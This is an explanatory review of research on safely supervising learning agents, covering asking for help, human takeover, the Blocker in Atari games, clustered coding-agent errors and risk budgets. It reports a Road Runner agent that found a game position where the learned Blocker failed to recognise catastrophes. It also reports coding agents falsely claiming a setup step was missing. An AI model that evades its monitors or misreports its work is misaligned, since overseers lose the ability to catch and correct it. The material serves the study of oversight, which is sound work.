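The supervisor in this construction follows a policy with no pattern at all, but few real doctors do. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the supervisor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the policies in a class can produce every combination of two possible answers. The class "low dose below some cut-off, high dose above it" has a VC dimension of 1, because with two different patients, no such policy can give the high dose only to the one with the lower number.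 If the VC dimension is finite, the theory also requires that cases do not concentrate too heavily in any small region. If the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite, the theory drops that requirement and holds even when an adversary chooses the cases.

### Limiting both the number and the cost of mistakes

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm builds on Hedge, a standard method for learning which of many policies to follow. Hedge gives each policy a weight and, in each round, follows one at random in proportion to the weights. When it learns the right answer, it reduces the weight of every policy that got the case wrong. Suppose two policies start with a weight of 1, and each mistake halves a policy's weight. If one policy makes three mistakes and the other makes none, their weights are 1/8 and 1, so Hedge follows the better policy with probability 8/9.

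Ordinary Hedge learns the right answer in every round. The modified version learns it only by asking:

1. With a fixed probability, the agent queries the supervisor and updates the weights.
2. Otherwise, Hedge proposes an action, and the agent finds the nearest stored case in which the supervisor took that same action.
3. If that case is close enough, the agent takes the proposed action. If not, it queries the supervisor and stores the answer.

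The comparison case must involve the same action. If Hedge proposes the high dose, a very similar patient who received the low dose is no evidence that the high dose is safe.

The random queries limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much harm each mistake can do. Suppose there are a million rounds, one number describes each case, and L is 1. These estimates ignore the other constants and the logarithms in the bounds. The agent asks at random in 10% of rounds and treats cases as close if they differ by at most 0.0001. The distance check adds about 10,000 queries, or 1% of rounds. The agent makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so its regret is about 0.01.

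With n numbers describing each case, the bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The same simplified calculation for a million rounds gives:

| Numbers describing a case | Distance that counts as close | Mistakes | Rounds with a query | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 25% | 0.06 |
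| 5 | 0.08 | 4 | 53% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 72% | 0.52 |

In ten dimensions, the space is so large that the agent has to treat quite different cases as close. It makes only about two mistakes, but each could add 27 percentage points to the risk. The guarantee therefore allows roughly even odds of disaster, even though the supervisor answers 72% of the questions. Lowering the regret to 0.01 would take about 10^42 rounds.

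The omitted factors matter too. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, and including just that factor raises the one-dimensional regret from 0.01 to 0.14. In ten dimensions it raises the bound above 7, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1.

When each case is described by one number, Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler method whose bounds have explicit constants. The agent divides the range into small intervals, asks once in each interval it encounters, and reuses the answer there. After a certain number of cases fall in an interval, the agent splits it in half and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. Suppose the supervisor's policy has a single cut-off, L is 1, and a million cases lie between 0 and 1. If the intervals are 1/20,000 wide and split after 50 cases, the agent makes at most 100,000 queries and its regret is at most 0.01.

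A hospital could therefore get a useful guarantee if one or two measurements captured the danger. With ten, the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but is little help in deciding how many doctors to employ. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent might do much better on real patients, who tend to resemble one another. But if the hospital let the agent ask less often for that reason, the guarantee would no longer apply, and the hospital would be relying on its own experience.

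### When actions have lasting consequences

So far, the supervisor has been evaluated on the cases that the agent encountered. This can make an agent look better than it is when its actions affect what happens next. If the agent steers a robot into a pit, even the best supervisor can do nothing useful from there, so the agent appears to have no further regret.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) removes this flaw by comparing two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the supervisor, so an agent in the pit is compared with a supervisor who never fell in. In this setting, nobody resets the agent after a failure, there can be infinitely many situations, and the agent must earn a high reward as well as avoid disaster.

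The proof builds up the result in three steps:

1. Take any algorithm that learns well when it sees every right answer. Make it ask at random and learn only from the answers it receives.
2. Add the distance check, so that the agent also asks about unfamiliar inputs. The resulting algorithm avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the supervisor.
3. Show that any algorithm with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the supervisor in an environment with lasting consequences.

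The third step is surprising because avoiding disaster does not usually ensure good performance. An agent that does nothing may be safe, for example. The step works because the safety guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, including definitions under which a catastrophe is ending up somewhere the supervisor would probably not have gone. An agent that avoids catastrophe under all of these definitions has to stay close to the supervisor's path, so it collects a similar reward.

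Both the total regret and the number of queries now grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds in one dimension, the agent asks in about 3% of rounds and loses an average of 0.03 per round, on a scale where the maximum reward is 1. In ten dimensions, it asks in about 53% of rounds and loses an average of about 0.53 per round. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent data before it starts could greatly reduce the number of queries, since it would no longer have to learn about every region by asking.

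### Acting or abstaining without a supervisor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a case where the agent has nobody to ask. In each round, the agent can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit, which means following a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that committing is beneficial in the most familiar case and that the reward changes gradually with distance from that case. It observes a reward, with some noise, only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining.

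They prove two impossibility results, the first about agents that explore without caution. Suppose losses grow in proportion to distance, and extreme cases are common enough that the average distance is infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round, as many standard algorithms do, then has infinite expected regret from that round alone.

The second result shows that caution also has limits. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds and every case is at a distance of 1,000. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 999 at once. An agent that never commits may miss out on 1,000, and an agent that commits once may lose 999. The agent has no milder cases from which to learn which is true. No algorithm can guarantee vanishing average regret when cases keep getting more remote in this way.

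Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only within a trusted region around the most familiar case and abstains everywhere outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 14 for a million rounds. The algorithm divides the region into small boxes and keeps the average observed reward for each. It commits in a box until it is confident that committing there is harmful, allowing for noise and for differences between cases within the box. After that, it always abstains in that box.

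This makes the agent bold inside the region and completely passive outside it. It will make some bad choices inside, but the limited radius keeps its losses bounded. If the cases come independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds increases. Ignoring constants, the main part of the bound in one dimension is about 0.01 per round over a million rounds, but a logarithmic factor of about 190 raises this to 1.9. An agent that always abstained would lose at most 1 per round compared with the best policy, so at this scale the bound is no better than the one for always abstaining.

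Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that errors in their model are irreversible only relative to a given number of rounds, since a long enough run could make up for any finite loss. No number of rounds could make up for a patient's death. The model also requires a harmless way to abstain. An email agent can leave a message unsent, but a car in the fast lane has no such option. Other methods limit risk by letting an agent explore only while its results stay close to a baseline.

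### Preparing for the worst plausible world

An older line of research uses Bayesian inference instead of distance. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of how the world might work, and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent that ignores the least likely models and plans for the worst of the rest. A "95% pessimistic" agent collects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability is just over 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these models.

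Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also needs a supervisor. In each round, it draws one plausible model of the world and one of the supervisor, and uses them to estimate how well the supervisor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, it lets the supervisor choose the action. It also defers if every option has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the supervisor and that the probability that it asks the supervisor approaches zero.

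Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. One possible model of the world matches the true model, except that all rewards are zero forever after a certain event. Until the event occurs, this "doomsday" model makes the same predictions as the true model, so no observation can favour the true model over it. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps considering the doomsday model and avoids causing the event. Nobody has to define the event or even recognise it as dangerous, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's models to represent.

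This protection requires extreme pessimism. The chance that the agent causes the event first is at most

(1 − the level of pessimism) / the initial probability of the doomsday model.

If that initial probability is one in a million, the agent must be 99.999999% pessimistic to keep the chance below 1%. It would have to take very unlikely models seriously, so it would avoid harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones. Cohen and Hutter also say that the calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models. They prove what happens in the long run but give no limit on the number of queries before then.

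Kosoy does give such limits, by assuming a finite number of situations and a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the supervisor. The supervisor must never enter a trap and must sometimes take the best action. The agent picks a plausible hypothesis, follows the best policy under it for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the supervisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If any hypothesis rules the action out, the agent lets the supervisor decide.

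Ignoring constants, Kosoy's bounds limit the agent to about 32 queries and an average regret of 0.03 over about a million rounds. The agent can also learn to outperform the supervisor, because its regret is measured against the best possible policy. But both bounds grow faster than the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, they are about 1,000 times larger, which makes the regret bound useless over this horizon.

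Later work applies Bayesian caution to other tasks. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an agent that imitates a demonstrator, with a setting that makes the imitation closer but prolongs the period of queries. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and Cohen, 2024) derives upper limits on the probability of harm from the theories that remain plausible given the data. The simplest cautious approach is to use the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts.

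The Bayesian agents need a list of models that includes the true one, and enough computing power to update it. The agents that Plaut and colleagues design avoid these requirements but depend on a measure of distance and a known class of policies, so both approaches need substantial prior knowledge.

### How well the assumptions hold

Every guarantee that involves a supervisor depends on the supervisor being safe. If a supervising doctor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, an agent with zero regret still has a 63% chance of causing one over 10,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no supervisor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent. How often real supervisors make such mistakes is an empirical question.

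Cohen and Hutter defend a weaker requirement, which is that the supervisor acts safely when asked. Their agent does not rely on the supervisor to notice danger in time. A person watching an agent might not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but they might be very unlikely to carry out that sequence themselves because it is complicated.

The assumption of a known policy class is harder to check. Suppose the hospital assumes that doctors use a single cut-off for kidney function, but the doctors also consider a drug interaction that the class leaves out. The agent might then be wrong in 5% of rounds however long it learns. In the one-dimensional example, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk. Over a million rounds, 50,000 mistakes could make a catastrophe more than 99% likely. The distance check still limits the risk from each mistake, but nothing now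 keeps the number of mistakes low.

The distance between cases also has to reflect danger. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, size alone would make the two cases look much more alike than they are. The agent needs a reliable way to tell how close a new case is to earlier ones, though it doesn't need to know the ideal way to describe cases. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains an open problem. Without local generalization, a single mistake can be fatal however similar the cases look. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in that setting, an agent that rarely asks for help fails even with a very simple class of policies.

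Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent could notice unfamiliar situations in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. In the 1,000 test levels it could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it towards the right-hand wall. The agent could ask for help from a second agent, which had been trained on levels like those in the test. The first agent did not learn during the test, so the experiment isolates the question of when to ask.

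The agent did better when it asked whenever it was unsure of its next move than when it never asked. But it mostly asked after reaching the wall, when it had already missed the coin. Asking at random worked significantly better. Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector of unusual inputs, which is closer to the distance check in the theory. Its best version, which used the agent's internal representation of the scene, did only about as well as asking at random.

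Trinh and colleagues showed that much better timing was possible. They trained a separate system on the test levels to decide when to ask, and it far outperformed every other method. The version given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. A version given only the original agent's internal representation learned to ask near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. The original agent had always succeeded by running right, so it had probably never learned to represent the coin. Its own measure of similarity therefore did not distinguish levels with the coin in the wrong place from any others. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for studying the choice between acting alone and handing over to an expert in a wider range of environments.

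## The case for people watching and taking over

An agent can ask for help only with dangers it notices. In the CoinRun experiment by Trinh and colleagues, for example, the agent usually asked too late. Supporters of human monitoring conclude that a person should decide when to step in. They also value each intervention as a lesson for the agent, because a supervisor who is watching can correct confident mistakes that the agent would not ask about.

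In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan describe a simulated car that was heading the wrong way. A monitor that called for help when the driving agent was uncertain gave a low probability of calling. They point out that an agent's uncertainty about a dangerous place can fall after a few visits, even if the place is as dangerous as before. The same problem occurs in robot training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists situations in which people have to step in, including when a robot misjudges the value of its actions and keeps moving away from the object it should reach. The robot's own estimates give it no reason to call for help, because they indicate that it is doing well.

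### Blocking catastrophes in video games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested the most demanding form of watching, in which a person sees every action before it takes effect. They called an action catastrophic if the overseer would never accept it, even from a beginner. Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so they picked one outcome in each of three games to treat as catastrophic.

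One of the researchers oversaw the agent for about 4.5 hours with the game slowed down. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set it to block too much rather than too little, and it replaced the overseer for the next 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

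| Game | Catastrophe | No oversight | Person, then Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | More than 10,000 (5,000 per million frames) | 100 per million frames |

A second group of agents received large penalties for catastrophes, but nobody blocked them, and they never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Once an agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it no longer received the penalty, and later updates gradually undid what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched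 off both learning and random choice. An online learning agent can therefore lose a safe habit by continuing to learn, so the Blocker had to stay on permanently.

In Road Runner, an agent learned to get around the Blocker, a model trained to imitate its supervisor. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate to a twentieth.

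The labour needed is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts, or about 4.4 hours. The total was low because a beginner attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples to train the Blocker would take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, would take at least a year.

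The chosen catastrophes were also easy to stop, because a safe move was still available at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is harder to stop, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier, and the overseer would have to be good at the game to prevent it.

### What a takeover teaches

Saunders and colleagues used human decisions to build a guard around the agent. Other work uses them to improve the agent itself. This work began as a fix for imitation learning, in which a robot copies recorded human demonstrations. A small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covers, where it makes a larger error, and so on. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the learner acts and an expert supplies the right action for the situations the learner reaches. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how later methods changed who decides when the expert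 acts. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the person decides when to take over, and the robot learns from what the person does.

Suppose a robot is pushing a plug towards a socket at the wrong angle. After its twelfth movement, a person takes over for five movements and then hands back control. HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy the person's five movements. RLIF learns from the takeover itself by giving the robot's twelfth movement a reward of −1, so it can work even if the person's movements were clumsy. Sirius uses takeovers both as examples and as evidence of how much the person trusted the robot, and weights the data accordingly.

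When a person takes over, RLIF may penalize the wrong movement, because the real mistake could have been a crooked grip earlier on. Reinforcement learning can correct for this over many attempts. If crooked grips keep leading to takeovers, the estimated value of gripping that way falls. The absence of a takeover is harder to interpret, because the person may have approved of what the robot was doing or may have been looking elsewhere.

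Xue and colleagues argue that learning directly from people's decisions to step in copies their timing mistakes. In their simulator, a monitor trained this way called for help near a hazard even though the car was driving correctly, probably because the people had been overcautious there. They instead have a second agent decide when to call the person, who then judges whether the call was justified. This gives the person time to think but loses the main advantage of watching, because nobody is looking for the dangers that the second agent misses.

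### Robots that learn from corrections

Recent experiments apply these ideas to robots doing long, awkward jobs. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Robots using the model folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes took over to correct mistakes. A second model estimated how many steps remained until success, and the robot learned to favour actions that improved on that estimate. Every correction counted as a good action, and the researchers acknowledge that this assumes the experts always correct well.

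For the boxes, the robot trained in two rounds, each using 600 attempts without interventions and 360 with them. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. The robot then folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within the ten-minute limit. Since it learned from corrections and its own attempts together, it is unclear how much the corrections contributed. In a separate test without corrections, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up and succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone. They do not expect corrections to improve subtler qualities such as speed, partly because taking over interrupts the robot's work.

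Those robots learned between rounds of attempts, whereas Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Deploying*, updated a shared model while 16 two-armed robots were working. The robots restocked groceries, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes, and people took over when they judged it necessary. Each method ran for four hours, which produced about 60 hours of experience across the robots. The average score rose to 0.95, from 0.76 for a model trained only on demonstrations. Much of this gain came before deployment, since training on stored successes and failures had already raised the score to 0.88.

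HG-DAgger reached 0.85 from the same starting point. On the four longer jobs it scored 0.73, compared with 0.91 for the method that also learned from failures and rewards, and its tea-making got slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that people's corrections are inconsistent and cover too few situations. A step on the longer jobs that needed a second try earned half marks, so 0.91 does not mean that 91% of the drinks were flawless.

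Lin and colleagues measured how much of the training a person had to control. They compared HIL-SERL, in which a person corrects a robot arm throughout training, with a system that automates most of the corrections. The table gives the percentages.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Steps under human control | Success, automated help | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ring | 83 | 39 | 88 | 0.3 |
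| Inserting a tube | 85 | 40 | 92 | 2.6 |
| Inserting a USB plug | 90 | 52 | 97 | 1.0 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85 | 63 | 87 | 0.01 |
| Folding a towel | 75 | 77 | 85 | 0 |
| Average | 84 | 54 | 90 | 0.8 |

With HIL-SERL, a person steered the robot for about 32 minutes of every hour it operated. Automated help reduced this to about 28 seconds. The automated system chooses between letting the robot act, guiding it back towards a recorded demonstration, and running a planned sequence of movements. It learns which choice works best as the robot improves. An earlier version, *UniIntervene* (2026), reported 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL and a higher success rate. In the later comparison, *UniIntervene* again needed much less human control than HIL-SERL, but its success rate was the same.

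These figures include only the steps that a person controlled. The automated system still relies on human takeover as its safety backstop, so someone has to watch it, which is tiring even when nothing happens. The system also needs demonstrations and a workable plan for each task, and it has no plan for dangers that nobody foresaw.

Good help can also make it hard to tell whether the robot still needs it. Lin and colleagues therefore withhold the automated help for short periods and measure the robot's progress. The periods lengthen after several successes in a row and shorten if the robot strays too far. A human supervisor who always steps in early has the same problem, because they never see whether the robot could have recovered on its own.

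*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned. It advises operators to complete the task themselves in the first three to five attempts. After that, when the robot goes badly wrong, they should let it explore until time runs out, and demonstrate the whole task again if it fails five times in a row. This advice is reasonable if the worst outcome is a dropped plug and safety boundaries contain the robot, but it is bad near a hot stove, where the supervisor has to step in before the robot has learned anything from its mistake.

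People also step in for reasons other than preventing harm. In a *Q-OIL* (2026) experiment, eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks and tended to take over when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person and task. *Q-OIL* therefore uses corrections as loose guidance instead of examples to copy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses no corrections. Its 96 robots learn from their own attempts, while people label the outcomes and reset the scene. Corrections are one of several ways to teach a robot, so the case for watching rests more heavily on the harm that people prevent.

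### Errors that come in clusters

A supervisor who watches an agent for hours needs a rule for taking control and for giving it back. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, base such a rule on the idea that one error makes others more likely. In one of their examples, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although an earlier search had found the right one. This was an action incident, in which the agent does something unsuitable. Later the agent reported that a setup step was missing, although the code it had inspected contained that step. This was a state incident, in which the agent has a false picture of the project. That picture can remain in the agent's working notes and mislead it again.

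Yan and colleagues describe this with a Hawkes process, a model first developed in 1971 for events that trigger further events. The expected rate of incidents of type i at time t is

λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s).

Here μᵢ is the baseline rate, which applies even if nothing has gone wrong. The sum runs over all earlier incidents, where j is the incident's type and s is when it happened. The function φᵢⱼ gives the amount each incident still adds to the rate, and this amount shrinks over time.

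Suppose a coding agent has a baseline of 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident raises that rate by 0.5, an increase that then halves every hour. Just after an incident, the expected rate is 0.6. If nothing else goes wrong, it falls to 0.35 after one hour and 0.12 after five. Each incident directly triggers 0.72 others on average, and those trigger more, so the average cluster contains about 3.6 incidents. If careful checking halves the effect of past incidents, the average cluster shrinks to about 1.6. Checking after an error is therefore worth more than preventing the next error alone, because it also prevents the errors that one would have triggered.

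The same numbers lead to a simple rule for takeover. Suppose human control costs an extra $30 an hour, each incident costs $100, and a person in control prevents all the incidents that earlier ones would have triggered. Ignoring longer chains of errors, a takeover saves money while past incidents raise the rate by more than 0.3 incidents an hour. The person should take over right after the first incident and hand back control about 44 minutes later if nothing else has gone wrong. If each handover also had a cost, it would make sense to switch less often.

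Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help to predict later ones. They used AgentLogs, a collection of records of coding agents at work on GitHub, a site for sharing software. They identified errors in 163 sessions from five projects and kept 78 sessions, with 52 incidents, for testing. They then compared a model that used the history of incidents with one that used only the context, such as the project and the age of the session. The history model scored 15.3 points higher on a logarithmic scale for predicting the timing and type of incidents, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 25.2. Averaged over the 52 incidents, this is equivalent to giving each one a probability about a third higher.

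The second test used 950 runs of ODCV-Bench, in which agents pursue goals that can conflict with their constraints. The runs contained 9,017 decisions and 270 failures. The gain was 4.2 points per 1,000 decisions (interval 1.9 to 7.0). At the average failure rate, that corresponds to a probability about 15% higher for each failure.

These gains are modest, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because the error labels are provisional and they had tried other versions of the model first. Clustering also does not prove that one error causes the next, because a difficult session could cause several errors that do not affect one another. In that case, the supervisor would still be right to expect more errors after the first, but correcting the first would not prevent the others.

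To study takeover, the researchers simulated a project in which past incidents cause new ones and checking weakens that effect. A controller learned when a person or the AI should be in charge and how much the person should check. Its score combined the quality of the project with penalties for operation, checking, risk and handovers. The table gives average scores over 4,096 simulated runs, and higher scores are better.

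| Policy | AI in control at the start | Person in control at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned switching, with timing of incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Person throughout | – | −96.0 |

Learned switching did better than keeping either the person or the AI in charge throughout, but only when the controller had the timing of incidents. When it had the number of incidents but not their timing, it did worse than leaving the person in charge. In an example run, the controller became more likely to switch to the person after incidents. As time passed without incidents under human control, it reduced the checking and became more likely to return control to the AI.

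How much supervision was worthwhile depended heavily on the model's assumptions. When runs began with the AI in control, the person was in charge 46% of the time at the standard triggering strength, 0.9% at half that strength and 74% at one and a half times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the person's share from 76% to 14%. A company would need good estimates of triggering strength and the fixed cost to use the model for staffing decisions.

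The model also assumes that the supervisor sees every incident immediately. In the coding example, someone might notice the false report about the setup step only when the software fails. If an incident's effect halves every hour and the supervisor notices it after two hours, three quarters of the errors it will directly trigger have already happened. Yan and colleagues expect such delays to make sustained supervision more valuable than takeovers in response to incidents, but they leave that calculation for later work. Their controller also sets only the average rate of switching. At two switches an hour, the average wait is 30 minutes, so an emergency would still require a separate way to stop the agent immediately. The simulated AI never learns, so the results include only the protection that takeovers provide, not what an AI could learn from them.

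### When the agent and the overseer both choose

In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study a human supervisor who learns when to check while the agent learns when to ask. At each step, the agent proposes an action and either goes ahead or asks. At the same time, the supervisor decides whether to trust the agent or check. The supervisor can change the action only if the agent asks and the supervisor checks.

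In the main version, both receive the same reward. In a test on a grid with patches of lava, entering the lava cost 50 points, and asking and checking cost 0.1 each. Suppose the next move has a 10% chance of entering the lava and that checking always prevents it. The expected rewards for that step are:

| | Person trusts | Person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes ahead | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| Agent asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

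The best result by far comes when the agent asks and the person checks. By the same calculation, they should do this whenever the risk is above 0.4%. But neither gains by changing alone, because asking loses 0.1 points if the person never checks, and checking loses the same amount if the agent never asks. The two can therefore settle into a pattern where the agent goes ahead without asking and the person trusts it, even when the risk is high.

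Overman and Bayati prove that one pair of policies has the lowest oversight penalty among the pairs that never cause a violation, and that neither side can safely lower that penalty alone. This does not rule out the bad arrangement in the table. In the grid test, both sides began by intervening about half the time, which gave them many chances to learn that asking and checking work well together.

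Another of their theorems concerns an agent that prefers acting alone to asking. Under certain conditions, if acting alone is better for the agent, it is no worse for the person. This is true by definition when the two share a reward, so the difficulty is making sure they do. If their rewards can each differ from a common one by up to 0.01 per step, and each future step counts for 1% less than the one before, the guarantee allows the person to lose up to 4 points.

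In the grid test, lava appeared on the agent's usual route after its training ended. The simulated person knew which moves were immediately dangerous but not how to reach the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rates of asking and checking fell from about 50% to 28%. A supervisor who is worse at the task than the agent can therefore keep it safe if they can recognise the danger.

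Overman and Bayati then used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handled tools such as email, payments and smart locks. The instructions left out important details. One user asked the assistant to place a first trade on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, without giving an amount or saying whether to buy or sell. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters learned the roles of agent and overseer. Over ten training runs, the results on scenarios held back for testing were:

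| | Agent asks | Overseer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Both learned to concentrate oversight on the risky steps, although in one run the agent still asked at 19% of the safe ones. But the overseer was a language model that had practised on similar scenarios, with a penalty for each harmful outcome. A human supervisor would have no such practice with a danger that nobody had foreseen. Overman and Bayati deliberately leave out human overrides when the agent goes ahead, because they want to study what makes an agent defer willingly. A person who sees a danger that the agent has missed therefore cannot intervene.

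## The case for fixing risk limits in advance

A person watching an agent has to notice a danger, judge how serious it is and act, sometimes within seconds and after hours without incident. That judgment may vary from person to person and with fatigue. Supporters of risk limits would rather decide beforehand how much harm is tolerable and what should happen when the agent reaches that point. With a daily cap on refunds, for example, nobody has to decide during the day whether the refunds look suspicious enough to stop.

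Clinical trials provide another reason to fix limits in advance. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, explain that researchers with US government health funding must register a trial's design before it starts. If researchers improvise changes to a learning algorithm halfway through, other scientists cannot tell exactly which treatment the trial tested. A response agreed in advance avoids this problem because it is part of the registered design.

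Since the agent must explore in order to learn, a useful limit has to leave room for some failures.

### A budget for experiments

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical company, Zonlex, that wants a learning algorithm to choose the content of its landing page. Zonlex cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point, but ordinary bandit algorithms experiment heavily at the start. The company could test new pages on only 10% of its visitors, but it might then take too long to find the best page.

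Wu and colleagues instead compare the agent with a baseline, which is the page the company already uses. After every round, the agent must satisfy

total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × what the baseline would have earned so far,

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is prepared to lose. The agent's budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and α is 0.1, so the agent must average at least 0.45. Each baseline round adds 0.05 to the budget, and a round that earns nothing removes 0.45. After 100 baseline rounds, the budget is 5. This allows 11 exploratory rounds even if they all earn nothing, because the total after 111 rounds would be 50 and the requirement would be 49.95. A twelfth such round would raise the requirement to 50.4 and break the limit. If a new page were known to earn at least 0.4, each trial would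 use at most 0.05 of the budget, and the same budget would allow 100 trials.

The agent does not know what the new pages earn, so the algorithm that Wu and colleagues propose works with ranges:

1. For each page, the agent calculates a range of plausible average rewards from the results so far.
2. It picks the page whose range has the highest top end.
3. It works out what its budget would be if every new page, in past trials and in this one, earned only the bottom of its range.
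4. If that budget is zero or more, it shows the page. Otherwise it shows the baseline.

The third step lets the agent use the gains from a good page to offset the risk of further experiments. At first, the agent must count each trial of a new page as earning nothing, which is a loss of 0.45. Once it has enough results to establish that the page earns at least 0.48, it counts every past trial of that page as a gain of 0.03 instead.

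A cruder method is to use the baseline until the budget could cover the worst losses of an ordinary algorithm, and then let that algorithm run freely. Ignoring constants, this multiplies the worst-case regret by 1/(α × baseline reward), which is 20 in the example. The method of Wu and colleagues instead adds a separate amount to the regret, which doubles if the company halves α. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In their simulations, with a baseline of 0.5, one better option and three worse ones, the average regret eventually came close to that of an unrestricted algorithm.

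In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues extend the idea to cases that differ, such as visitors with different interests. They assume that the expected reward is a weighted sum of features of the case and the action. The agent takes its preferred action only if it would meet the requirement under the worst set of weights that still fits the data. The regret added by this caution eventually stops growing, so it becomes negligible over a long enough run. They also argue that the limit makes a manager less likely to see heavy early losses and switch off an algorithm that would eventually have beaten the baseline.

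### What the budget takes for granted

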